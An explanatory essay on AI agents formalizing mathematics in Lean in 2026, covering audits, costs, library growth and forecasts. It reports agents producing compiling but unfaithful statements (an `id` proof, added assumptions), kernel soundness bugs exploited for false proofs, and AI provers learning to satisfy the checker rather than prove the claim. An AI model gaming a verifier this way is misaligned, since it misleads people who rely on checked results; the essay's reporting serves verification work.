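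In LeanMarathon, people wrote a file with the theorems to be formalized, and the agents did the rest. The longest chain of dependent work took 11.5 to 41 hours per run. The main design problem was to keep one agent's mistake from spoiling the others' work. All agents therefore share a single Lean file, and an agent proving a lemma may change only that lemma's proof, its description in ordinary language and a small region in front of it. If the lemma itself seems wrong, the agent must report it to a repair agent. In three runs, 135 such contributions went into the shared file without a conflict. Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

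Theo lets a researcher step in at any point. A computer scientist with limited knowledge of Lean worked with the system throughout the formalization of one STOC paper by Pham.

What Theo may assume matters more. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues let it take results from earlier literature as axioms, each with a citation, because a referee does not re-prove cited results either. Two of the seven papers needed no such axioms, since Theo proved the cited results too. Four others rest on two or three each. Using these axioms can make a formalization much shorter. One of the OpenAI manuscripts, on planar point sets with many unit distances, appears to be the Erdős counterexample for which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean. Theo's version has 14,831 lines and two axioms. The shorter version may be enough for an author who wants to know whether a new argument is sound, but it depends on the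 two assumed statements being correct. The team compared them with their sources by hand.

The formalization of Pham's paper also needed an axiom. The paper's main result turns a "fractional" cover of a set family, in which a set can count as a half or a third, into an ordinary cover at a limited extra cost. Both main theorems depend on a bound in Lemma 2.9, and the published proof of that bound uses Lemma 2.6. Theo found a counterexample to Lemma 2.6 as stated, and Lean confirmed it. An expert agreed that the proof has a gap. The bound and the theorems may still be true, but Theo could not prove the bound and so assumed it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues count the paper among their seven successes. It was a success as a check on the literature, since reviewers at a demanding conference had missed the error, but the formalization is incomplete because the central inequality is the paper's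 own claim and nobody has proved it.

The exercise left out some main results. A well-known 2010 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a fast algorithm for learning a mixture of two bell curves. Theo formalized the theorem that six averages of the data determine the mixture, but not the algorithm, because the system does not yet handle proofs about algorithms.

### The unfaithful items

Four experts in optimization, all with experience of large Lean projects, audited the output of Paper2Lean, with two examining each paper. They called an item faithful if it kept the meaning and scope of the original in the context of the whole paper. They found 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7 percent. (The paper-by-paper figures total 24 failures among 497 items.) All the unfaithful items compiled and had complete proofs.

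Bai and colleagues show two of the failures in full. One comes from a remark in a paper by Abbas and Attouch that the path followed by a certain system converges in a strong sense if a function Φ that helps define the system has the "Kadec–Klee property". The checking agent approved a formal statement that omits the path and both assumes and concludes the Kadec–Klee property. Its proof is the single word `id`, Lean's name for the function that returns its input. The original remark opens with "By a similar argument", and the agents apparently did not work out what the argument was supposed to show.

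The other failure is harder to spot. Adly and Attouch proved that a moving point slows down steadily, with its speed shrinking faster than 1/*t*. They first show that the speed tends to zero and construct an auxiliary vector field with several useful properties. The formal version assumes these intermediate facts instead of proving them. Its conclusion is still right, but the theorem now applies only where someone has already proved those facts, which is much of the work.

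The procedure allows this error because, after repeated failures to prove an item, the agents may add assumptions that they judge to be missing from the statement. Sometimes they are right. A paper by Moudafi and Oliny, for example, invokes a condition "by hypothesis" in the middle of a proof although the theorem never lists it, and the reviewers accepted the formal version that included it. A reviewer has to read the proof as well as the theorem to tell whether an added assumption was left out of the statement by mistake or just makes the proof easier.

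An error rate of 4.3 percent sounds small until one applies it to a whole paper. The papers in the sample have about 25 items each. Assume that every item is faithful with probability 473/494 and that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one item makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Then

- the expected number of unfaithful items in a paper of 25 is 25 × 21/494, or about 1.1;
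- the probability that all 25 are faithful is (473/494)²⁵, or about 0.34.

Two-thirds of papers would contain at least one misstatement. The faithfulness rate per item would have to rise to about 99.6 percent for nine in ten papers to be entirely faithful.

The independence assumption is too pessimistic here. It predicts about seven clean papers among the 20, but the reviewers found 13, so an author's chance of a clean result was about two in three. Three of the other seven papers had five or six failures each. Errors probably cluster because items share definitions and because some authors leave more unsaid. An author still can't tell from the compiler whether a result is clean, and one false definition can spoil a whole group of theorems.

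Lean's conventions produced similar errors in LeanMarathon, where agents caught them. One target theorem puts an upper bound on an infinite sum. Lean assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge, so the first formal version was true of divergent sums only because of that convention. An agent reported the problem, and the system added a convergence condition. In other cases an agent tested a proposed lemma on particular values and got 1 ≤ 0 or 4/3 ≤ 2/3, which showed that a hypothesis was missing. Such checks are easy to run and remove errors, but the Kadec–Klee remark shows that some still get through.

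Even a sound formalization can leave the reviewer with a decision that requires some mathematical knowledge. Pham's theorem is about an integer *t* larger than 0 and divides by log *t*, while Theo's version requires *t* to be larger than 2. This stricter condition changes only the constant. The original is undefined at *t* = 1, because log 1 is 0, and the case *t* = 2 follows from *t* = 3, because a cover that uses sets of at most two elements also uses sets of at most three.

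### The price of a paper

Formalizing the seven papers would have cost Soltani Moakhar and colleagues $13,681 at Claude's list prices, an average of just under $2,000 each. The cheapest, on covering the edges of a graph with cycles, would have cost $438, and the most expensive, on mixtures of bell curves, $4,527. The team paid only about $1,200 because they used a flat-rate subscription for six months. This discount depends on how the provider prices its subscriptions, so it could disappear.

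Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their three runs at $257, $189 and $624, using GPT-5.5 list prices. Garg used about a week's quota of a $200 monthly plan on each paper, or roughly $50.

For Paper2Lean, only token counts are available, ranging from 11 million for a nine-page paper to 275 million for a 30-page one. Theo's tokens cost an average of about 93 cents per million, because most were text the agents had already read, for which the provider charges little. If the same average applied to Paper2Lean, a typical paper would have cost around $100. That estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because prices differ between models and it excludes the supporting library and the final tidying of proofs. Token use also depends on the model. When Bai and colleagues compared GPT-5.6-Terra with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on three of the papers, both proved all 81 items, but DeepSeek's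 model used 3.4 times as many tokens for the proofs.

A bill of $50 to $2,000 is modest compared with the month Tao would have needed to formalize a result of his own, at least for an author with a research grant. Reviewers' time may now be the greater constraint. Two experts per paper is more than many journals can arrange for ordinary refereeing, and few mathematicians can read Lean.

### Theorems that Lean cannot yet state

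Optimization and combinatorics suit current systems because their theorems mostly concern numbers, functions, sets and graphs. Buzzard's postdocs tried to write formal statements, without proofs, for recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals, to find out how much of the rest of mathematics is within reach. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes the aim as producing hundreds of formal statements from top journals, which would give AI systems clear targets.

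Xena's *The Annals Challenge* announces the release of the first 50 statements. They cover about 20 percent of the papers that the *Annals* has published since 2020, which implies roughly 250 papers in total. The team had to build many new definitions, which mathlib has accepted. Xena calls getting anywhere near 100 percent a "formidable challenge". A main theorem may mention, for example, the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold or cuspidal automorphic representations of a reductive group, and each of these depends on layers of other concepts that someone would first have to define in Lean.

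The 50 statements could be used to test AI provers, but the 20 percent figure comes without a count of how many AI has proved. For now the challenge measures how much of current mathematics Lean can express. Formalizing complete proofs would probably take far more work than Paper2Lean's papers did, because an *Annals* paper usually depends on a deep literature of its own. The Fermat run showed that AI agents can formalize such a literature when a company pays for it, but it is unclear whether an author could get the same done for a new paper.

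Missing foundations also stopped Garg's four unfinished papers. Two need results on computational complexity, one needs random processes with stopping times, and the last needs a convergence theorem for a standard optimization method. Researchers in those fields use this material every week. AI systems can write such definitions themselves, and Theo does. But errors do the most harm in definitions, because every later theorem depends on them and people may never check them again.

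### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released an unusually large batch of new mathematics. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If formalization were routine anywhere, it would probably be routine at OpenAI, which has ample computing power, its own mathematicians and a strong interest in being believed.

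Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Formalizing a proof in Lean would catch this kind of sign error.

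OpenAI has promised to add more formalizations as they become available, Business Standard reports in *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The company also acknowledges that the level of verification varies and that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. None of these accounts explains why only some results have Lean proofs.

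Difficult subject matter can explain only part of it. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published two months earlier, the model formalized all ten arguments, including one from operator algebras, where formal libraries are thin. But ten results are easier to finish formalizing than several hundred. Cost may also have played a part. OpenAI says that the tokens for finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at list prices, or $200 per solution, while Theo's formalizations cost on average ten times as much apiece. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that finding a proof can now be cheaper than formalizing it. If so, a company that produces proofs in bulk will tend to publish them before checking them in Lean.

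### Keeping machine-written code alive

A formalization that compiles today will need updating later because Lean and mathlib both change, as Anthropic found with its Fermat proof. Smaller projects have the same problem, and a mathematician who has paid for an unattended run may not be able to repair the result.

Mathlib's maintainers solve this problem for their own library by insisting that each concept be defined once, in a general form, with lemmas that make it easy to use. AI agents working on a single paper tend to define only what that paper needs. In one of Bai's papers, the agents described a moving object by supplying its velocity, its acceleration and the derivatives of the energy as separate inputs. The description was faithful, but every later theorem had to repeat that these inputs were the derivatives in question. The team rewrote the definition using mathlib's derivative,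 which made the theorems much shorter. They refined all 20 papers by hand in this way before releasing them.

Agents can do some of this work. After each batch of papers, Paper2Lean looks for definitions that several papers share and merges them into the common library. LeanMarathon extended one of its finished formalizations to two more theorems and reused all 59 existing pieces unchanged, although this reuse was only within one project and by the system that had written the code.

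Garg openly accepts this trade-off. His repository has 986,391 lines, more than half of mathlib by Lee's count. Agents move a result into the shared part when they judge that other papers will need it. People check the statements in each paper, which are in a short separate file, but nobody curates the shared library. A second, independent team working under the same name instead has Lean experts write the main definitions and AI systems help with proofs. Its library grows more slowly but should be easier to build on, and Garg hopes to adopt its definitions later.

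Compile times are a further burden, because a slow proof delays every rebuild of the project. Lean normally sets a fixed limit on the computing steps for each declaration, but Zhang and colleagues at first switched it off. Their agents then relied heavily on general-purpose tactics, which search for a proof by brute force, and one runaway search could stall a whole build. After the team set a limit again and gave the agents written advice on efficient proofs, the agents used more direct arguments.

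### Can the checker be fooled?

All of this assumes that Lean accepts only valid proofs. During 2026 several people showed that it sometimes accepted invalid ones.

The bug that Trail of Bits, a security company, turned into a mock proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was outside the kernel. Lean can evaluate an expression by reasoning from its logical definition or, faster, by compiling it and running it as a program. The two methods disagreed about a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program returned the entire original. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which Lean can derive Fermat's Last Theorem.

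A proof can use compiled results only through the `native_decide` tactic, which adds an axiom that the compiler was right, so running `#print axioms` reveals the trick immediately. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and closed the remaining mismatch within five days.

A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was more serious, because Lean's kernel accepted it. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`, that the conjecture is false. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean team says it had a fix ready in an hour, in an account that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for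 Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug was in how the kernel handled "nested inductive types", which are data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. If such a type had a parameter that its definition never used, the kernel didn't check that parameter properly (Lean release notes, 2026). A hostile program could exploit this to get any theorem accepted.

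Comparator did not help in this case. Its isolated replay protects against files that tamper with Lean while Lean is running. Lean's release notes (2026) describe a kernel bug from a week earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required this kind of tampering, so it could not get past comparator. Comparator's check of statements could not catch Kumar's theorem either, because the theorem did state the negation of the Collatz conjecture. The error was in the proof, and replaying the proof in the same kernel did not expose it.

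The remedy for a kernel bug is to check proofs with a kernel that someone else wrote as well, such as nanoda, which did not have this bug. Yet the false proof also passed nanoda, as the blog Machine Logic recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, because Kumar had built it to exploit a second, unrelated bug there. Someone else had already reported that bug, and nanoda's developers fixed it around that time. A false proof can therefore still pass several independent kernels, but whoever constructs it must find a separate fault in each and exploit them all in a single proof. An honest mistake is very unlikely to do that. Lean's release notes likewise warn that some kernel bugs get past comparator unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

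Deliberate attacks pose a separate problem, as do AI systems that have learned to produce whatever the checker accepts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already stumbled on one such loophole. A LessWrong post, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, sets out a wager on whether an incorrect Lean proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year. Both sides can cite the Collatz case, because the checkers failed but anyone who read the proof, including Claude, could see the cheat. They could see it because the proof was readable. A false step would be much harder to find among the million or more lines that an AI system can now write in a few weeks. Readers would then depend on further checkers, ideally ones with their own correctness proofs, like the two that examined the Riemann proof.

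## When did mathematicians expect it, and on what grounds?

Most mathematicians who wrote about AI and formalization before 2026 expected AI formalization to arrive, but few said when. Christian Szegedy and other AI researchers were more willing to name a year. Terence Tao gave the clearest date of any mathematician when he said, in about 2024, that he expected AI to help authors formalize their papers in around five years. Most of the other forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong, so the reasons behind them are more useful than the dates.

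### Gowers's imagined computer

In 2000 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, published an essay with a section called "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?" Kontorovich reprints part of it, a dialogue between a mathematician and a computer set "in two to three decades' time", between 2020 and 2030. The mathematician asks whether every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three equally spaced members. The computer says yes, because the spacing can be zero. When the mathematician rules that out, the computer suggests an induction that doesn't help. It then builds an example, notices that large parts of it repeat, and derives a bound from the pattern.

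Gowers wanted the computer to be very helpful without "doing anything particularly clever". In September 2025 Kontorovich found the dialogue "eerily similar" to conversations with chatbots, so Gowers got the date right. But nobody in the dialogue formalizes anything, and the assistant Gowers predicted, one for finding proofs, is not on the ladder of formalization. His joke about the zero spacing is still an early example of the fidelity problem. Zero fits the wording of the question but not its meaning, just as *p* = 0 satisfied the unfaithful statement about primes.

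### Tao's argument from effort

In November 2014 Tao sat on a panel of prize-winning mathematicians and predicted that they might one day write papers "in some language which some smart software will convert to a formal language". The author would get an error message wherever the computer could not follow a step. Hartnett reports in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that the moderator and the other laureates found this preposterous. Tao was describing formalization of most new papers, and he gave no date. He also expected projects with hundreds of collaborators. He had taken part in large online collaborations where moderators had to check every contribution by hand, and he came to think such projects needed automatic checking.

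Tao first tried Lean in October 2023, when he began formalizing a ten-page paper about an inequality. He thought it might take a week, but it took almost four. Partway through, Tao (2023) reported that each line of the proof was taking about an hour. His inexperience with Lean had slowed him down in the first week, but by then the tools were the bottleneck. This was a reason for optimism, since better tools would help every author.

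A week after finishing, Tao started to formalize a new 33-page paper he had written with Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. He split the proof into lemmas of about five lines and invited volunteers to claim them, and the work took three weeks. Tao had written little of the code and concluded that mathematicians could lead such projects without being skilled Lean programmers. Commelin replied that the project had attracted so much help because it was high-profile. That objection is sound, because volunteers reduce the author's effort but not the total, and there are too few of them to formalize most new papers.

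Tao expected AI to lower the ratio of the effort of formalizing a proof to the effort of writing it up from about ten to perhaps below one. He argued that once formalizing takes less effort, authors will have a reason to do it routinely. Asterisk's *Automating Math* points out that proof assistants have existed for nearly 40 years, that mathematicians were slow to adopt them, and that formalizing carries a large overhead. That overhead is a plausible explanation for the slow adoption.

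Better software alone had not brought the ratio close to one. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* quotes an older claim, apparently from the QED Manifesto of the 1990s, that experts could check a proof "within a factor of ten, often much better" of the time it took to write. That claim was about textbook mathematics, while Tao's factor of ten was for research, so the tools had probably improved. But the two figures give no reason to think the ratio would have reached one without AI.

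Tao's argument depends on what an author gains from formalizing a proof. Suppose that writing up the proof takes *w* weeks and formalizing it takes *r* times as long, or *rw* weeks.

- An author who does both spends (1 + *r*)*w* weeks. She will do so only if a checked proof is worth *rw* weeks to her. Nothing special happens when *r* drops from 1.1 to 0.9.
- An author who explains the proof to a machine and gets back both the paper and the Lean file spends only *rw* weeks. She saves time as soon as *r* is below 1, even if she doesn't care about formal verification.

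Tao had the second author in mind, but the systems of 2026 mostly serve the first. Paper2Lean, for example, starts from a finished PDF. So even if formalization comes to take very little effort or money, it can remain an extra task that authors skip.

Formalization now takes much less labor. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week to formalize. He supposes that a research page takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would need 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. OpenAI verified its proof in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are computing time, so the ratio of the two figures does not measure the labor saved. But Tao's argument is about the author's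 time, and running a computer overnight takes very little of it.

AI may also make checked proofs more valuable. Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would rather have a system that writes ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he can read the formal statements himself. Readers can judge a human author's reliability from the exposition and the handling of awkward cases, but they would have little basis for telling apart 100 papers a day from one source. The more mathematics AI writes, the more often authors and referees will want a formal proof, even when it takes extra work.

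By October 2026 Tao was worried about the focus on solving problems. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports a lecture in which he said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimizing for it alone is now "actively harmful" to mathematics. In the same article Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, predicts that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model that works at the level of a Fields medalist becomes available for $100 a month. He is talking about the price of finding proofs rather than formalizing them. Cheap formalization would relieve referees of some of their work, but they would still have to decide which results are worth publishing.

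### Four interviews from about 2024

The research organization Epoch AI asked Tao, Gowers, Richard Borcherds (another Fields medalist) and Evan Chen (an expert on the International Mathematical Olympiad) how AI would change mathematics. Epoch AI's article does not date the interviews, but they probably took place in the second half of 2024, because the article mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which came out that September, and describes the models of the time as struggling with research-level problems.

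Borcherds surmised that AI was "pretty close to being able to formalize an awful lot of human mathematics". He meant the existing literature, the top rung of the ladder, though he was forecasting only the ability to formalize it, not that the work would be done. The article gives no specific reason for his view of formalization. On AI in general, he recalled that strong chess players had said decades ago that computers would soon stop improving because they did not understand the game, but the computers kept improving. His forecast has held up well as a claim about capability, since within about two years AI systems had formalized a textbook, the sphere-packing proofs and Fermat's Last Theorem.

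Tao thought that AI could be useful for formalization in around five years, or about 2029. He pictured writing a paper by explaining the proof to an assistant that would help formalize it. By June 2026, AI was completing most of the lemma-filling tasks in one of his own projects, so he was about three years too cautious if "useful" means filling in lemmas. If it means an assistant that most authors use for whole papers, it is too early to judge the forecast, but the trials on ordinary papers suggest that 2029 is realistic in fields with good libraries.

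Borcherds and Tao both expected AI to take longer to do research than to formalize it. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years, and Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. The gap turned out to be small. ChatGPT found the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, and by June an AI system had formalized everything the argument relied on.

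Gowers and Chen gave reasons to want formalization but no date for it. Chen expected that a random sample of recent papers would show "mistakes everywhere", like untested software. Gowers compared the computer to a test tube in which a mathematician could shake a problem and see what comes out. Chen also saw the lack of training material for specialized fields as an obstacle, and Tao added that the relevant literature may be a dozen papers. The Fermat run partly tested this worry, because Claude had to formalize theory that mathlib did not contain. But that theory had been in print for decades, whereas a new paper's ideas may appear nowhere else.

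### Do formal libraries fall behind?

Jarod Alper, a geometer at the University of Washington, expected that techniques like those behind AlphaProof would "undoubtedly be applied soon" to theorems at the frontier of research. He made this forecast in *Embracing AI and Formalization* (Alper, 2025), an essay he first wrote in September 2024. He cautioned that in some fields it would take time to formalize the foundations first and to build good training data sets. He also believed that AI models needed more Lean code written by people.

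The prediction of "soon" was right, at least for showcase theorems. The condition looks too strict in hindsight, since the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem built on the human-written library mathlib but formalized the missing foundations themselves as they went along.

In his growth model, Kontorovich expresses the same concern as an inequality, δ > ε, where δ is the growth rate of mathematics and ε that of formal libraries. He did not measure either rate, and the inequality is doubtful if it compares percentages. Mathlib reached 2.3 million lines in nine years. Even if it grew at a steady pace, it added about 256,000 lines a year, or 11 percent of its present size. For δ to exceed that, all of mathematics would have to double in little more than six years, which is hard to believe.

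His pessimism makes more sense if one compares amounts rather than growth rates. The backlog of unformalized mathematics grows as long as more mathematics is produced each year than is formalized. Suppose that formal libraries contain 1 percent of existing mathematics and that mathematics grows by 4 percent a year. Each year's new mathematics is then four times the size of the entire formal library. If the library grows by 11 percent a year, the formalized share rises, but the backlog still gets bigger. That fits Kontorovich's experience of being unable to formally state most theorems he cared about.

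Kontorovich hoped that AI would close the gap. In reply to Huschenbeth's *Discussion* (2026) on the Lean community's chat, he wrote that AI formalization with periodic human help would be enough for his purposes.

In 2026, AI systems wrote far more Lean code than people ever had. Their code for the Erdős counterexample, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis comes to about 31 million lines, more than 13 times the size of mathlib. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that the Riemann proof alone is probably longer than all human-written Lean code.

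A fourth project is a better test because it covers a whole field instead of the route to one theorem. In November the startup Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong began in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. The company had doubted the project would work, because the definitions and theorems depend on one another throughout. It gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks in parallel. An Axiom employee said algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics until then.

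If the Stacks formalization is faithful, it weakens the claim that libraries can't keep up, but its faithfulness is quite uncertain. The account comes from the company, and code can compile even when some of its thousands of formal definitions don't match the originals. In the audit of Paper2Lean, experts found unfaithful statements in seven of 20 papers, all of which compiled.

Line counts also exaggerate how much the backlog has shrunk. The Fermat code contains a lot of repetition, and the Riemann proof is new mathematics, so it increases *M* as well as *L*. The manuscripts OpenAI released in October also increased *M*, and fewer than half of their main results came with a formal proof. AI speeds up both sides of Kontorovich's inequality, and it can now produce informal proofs more easily than formal ones.

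Missing definitions are a separate problem. Buzzard wrote in his post *Accelerating mathematics* that mathlib still lacks "literally hundreds of the definitions" in modern use. A machine-written library can supply its own, as Axiom's presumably does, but anyone combining results from two such libraries has to prove that their definitions agree. A reference on algebraic geometry also probably wouldn't define the Fukaya category, one of the concepts that keep recent *Annals* papers out of Lean. Machine-written code has removed the reason to think that libraries must keep falling further behind, but mathematicians in most fields still don't have a shared set of definitions to work with.

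### How Buzzard changed his mind

Buzzard's views are easier to trace than anyone else's because he repeatedly described how progress outpaced them. His five-year Fermat project began in 2024, and he promised his funder less than a full proof. People are cautious in grant proposals, but this one suggests that he did not expect a complete proof by 2029, whereas one arrived in August 2026.

He also slightly underestimated how fast his own team would work. In December 2025 someone asked when he would publish the formal statements of *Annals* theorems funded by his grant from Renaissance Philanthropy. He replied that it would be silly to publish just ten and that a substantial number would "maybe take us another year or so". The team wrote the statements with expert care and released 50 in August 2026, eight months later.

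AI-written proofs surprised him far more. In 2025 he had thought formalizing global class field theory was a fantasy, but the 1.2 million lines from GPT-5.6 Sol changed his mind. In a post on the Xena Project blog on 20 July 2026, he called large AI-generated developments of mathematics "inevitable".

Another episode in the Xena Project's post bears on whether AI can formalize flawed papers. Buzzard needed a theory of finite flat group schemes for his Fermat project. He gave classic papers on the subject to Claude Fable and ChatGPT, had them write an exposition, and passed it to Logos, a company with a formalization tool. On the first day of a workshop in July, Logos told him it had found an explicit counterexample to one claim in the exposition. Buzzard had read the text and missed the error. He was impressed that the AI had proved the claim wrong instead of reporting that it could not follow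 the argument. Mathematicians writing new papers would need this kind of report, because drafts contain mistakes.

He made his boldest forecast after the Fermat proof, in a post on the Xena Project blog on 4 September 2026. He wrote that if an AI swarm can formalize thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, "we will start to see formalization of modern research being done on the fly". That describes a stage at which most new papers are formalized, or nearly so. He gave no date beyond "in the future". Individual cases had already occurred, including the group-scheme counterexample that Claude Fable formalized in four hours, so his forecast is about how common this will become.

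The cost of the Fermat run gives his inference some support. If "thousands of pages" means at least 2,000, and the output tokens cost between $150,000 and $600,000, the output cost at most $300 per page. At that rate, a 30-page paper would cost up to $9,000. Including the agents' input would raise the figure, but many research grants could cover something of that order. The inference is weaker on fidelity because the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was already in mathlib. A new paper needs new statements and often new definitions, and someone has to check them.

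In a comment in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Buzzard also called the results of AI formalization "robust enough to be built upon" and pointed out that the proof has many layers. Claude was harsher in its own review, concluding that the code would fail most of mathlib's entry rules. Both can be right. The agents stacked thousands of theorems on top of one another, so the code supports further proofs inside the same project, but mathlib requires general theorems and definitions that people outside it can use.

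Buzzard also expects refereeing to become far less painful, and he wants to see which results in his field depend on facts that are only "known to the experts". He is openly suspicious of the Langlands program, a network of deep conjectures and theorems that links number theory to the study of symmetry, and he expects machines to flag incomplete arguments there "ruthlessly". Theo's discovery of a gap in a published computer science paper suggests this is realistic. But the Langlands program will be slower to check than combinatorics or optimization, because cuspidal automorphic representations are central to it, and Xena lists them among the concepts that make recent theorems hard even to state.

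## When did AI researchers and forecasting platforms expect it?

Most AI researchers and traders who gave a date or probability for formalizing hard mathematics expected it to happen later than it did. In 2021 Josef Urban offered to bet that Fermat's Last Theorem would have a formal proof by 2050, and Claude finished one in 2026. These forecasts are less informative about routine formalization because nearly all of them concern famous theorems or the discovery of new proofs. Only a few people, one of whom may have been joking, predicted what would happen to ordinary papers.

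### Szegedy's loop between translating and proving

In 2020 Christian Szegedy, later a co-founder of xAI, worked at Google and argued that autoformalization could lead to general AI. At a conference that July, Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, showed a diagram that connects a language model, a reasoning agent, a proof assistant and two collections of mathematics, one formal and one informal. Together they form a loop:

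1. The language model translates a statement from the informal collection into formal language.
2. The reasoning agent looks for a proof, and the proof assistant checks it.
3. Statements and proofs that pass join the formal collection.
4. Both models train on the larger collection, so they can translate and prove more in the next round.

People have written far more informal mathematics than formal, and the loop would turn the informal work into training data without waiting for humans to formalize it. *Towards Autoformalization of Mathematics and Code Correctness* (2023) quotes Szegedy's claim that success "would represent a breakthrough for general AI". According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024), he also foresaw a more modest benefit, checking mathematical papers.

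The third step is the weak point because the unfaithful statement about primes would pass it. A system that trains on whatever it can prove might also learn to produce mostly translations that are easy to prove. The loop therefore needs a separate check that translations preserve the original meaning, which is still the hardest part of formalization to automate.

Szegedy's best-known forecast is about finding proofs. In 2024 he and Tony Wu predicted that AI would "solve" mathematics, as it had chess, in two to three years, meaning by 2026 or 2027. This is the forecast that Tao thought a little aggressive. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when one can recover the input of a polynomial map from its output. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*,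 connects the result with a "supermathematician" that Szegedy had warned about roughly five years earlier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Szegedy was more accurate than most people about AI's ability to find proofs. The comparison with chess still overstates AI's abilities, because research mathematics, unlike chess, involves choosing the questions. Buzzard told Roytburg that the questions machines come up with are "abysmal", either boring or obviously true or false.

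Szegedy also had a commercial interest in autoformalization by then. The TWIML AI Podcast's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) introduces him as chief scientist of Morph Labs, a start-up working on it. He still argued that autoformalization would supply the training data for models that surpass human scientists.

### Urban's bets

Urban has worked on autoformalization since 2014 and believes he coined the term in this context. That year he gave a talk in Paris, and the outline in Urban, in *Inductive and Deductive AI over Large Formal Libraries*, includes the item "Betting (putting money where my mouth is)". The terms appear in a later set of slides, Urban, in *Advances in Formal Mathematics*:

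- Within 20 years, computers will prove 80 percent of the main lemmas in two formal libraries without help. The libraries are Mizar and Flyspeck, Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The slide specifies the hardware and library versions of 2014, when the figure was about 40 percent.
- Within 25 years, computers will translate half of the main statements in master's-level textbooks into formal language with the correct meaning.

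The first bet will be settled in 2034 and the second in 2039. The first was close to a linear extrapolation. Urban's earliest experiments, in 2003, had proved about 14 percent of the Mizar lemmas, so the share had grown by 26 points in 11 years. Another 20 years at that rate would bring it to 87 percent. Progress then sped up, and Urban (2022) reports in *Combining Learning and Deduction over Formal Math Corpora* that 75 percent of Mizar had been proved by July 2021. But that figure came from many runs with longer time limits, so it may not satisfy the hardware condition.

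A third bet also limits the hardware, which makes it hard to settle. In February 2016 Urban predicted that within 20 years a program running on 2016 hardware, with access to all the earlier Mizar results, would take at most a day to prove Zermelo's theorem that every set can be well-ordered. When the logician Harvey Friedman asked how much the estimate depended on the earlier results, Urban (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, replied that it was "just a wild guess", based on what his systems could already prove, how fast the methods had improved and which ideas he could try next. A proof from ChatGPT would not win this bet, because today's language models run in data centers.

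The bet on Fermat's Last Theorem, which also arose from an exchange with Friedman, has no such condition. Friedman doubted that machines could make the major intellectual "jumps" of serious mathematics. In *Clarification of Skepticism*, Urban (2021) offered to bet on a formal proof by 2050 and called the date "quite conservative". The formal proof came less than five and a half years later. Urban also estimated that by 2070 a machine would prove the theorem on its own, given only the axioms and the number theory needed to state it. Claude's run does not fulfill that prediction, because it followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument.

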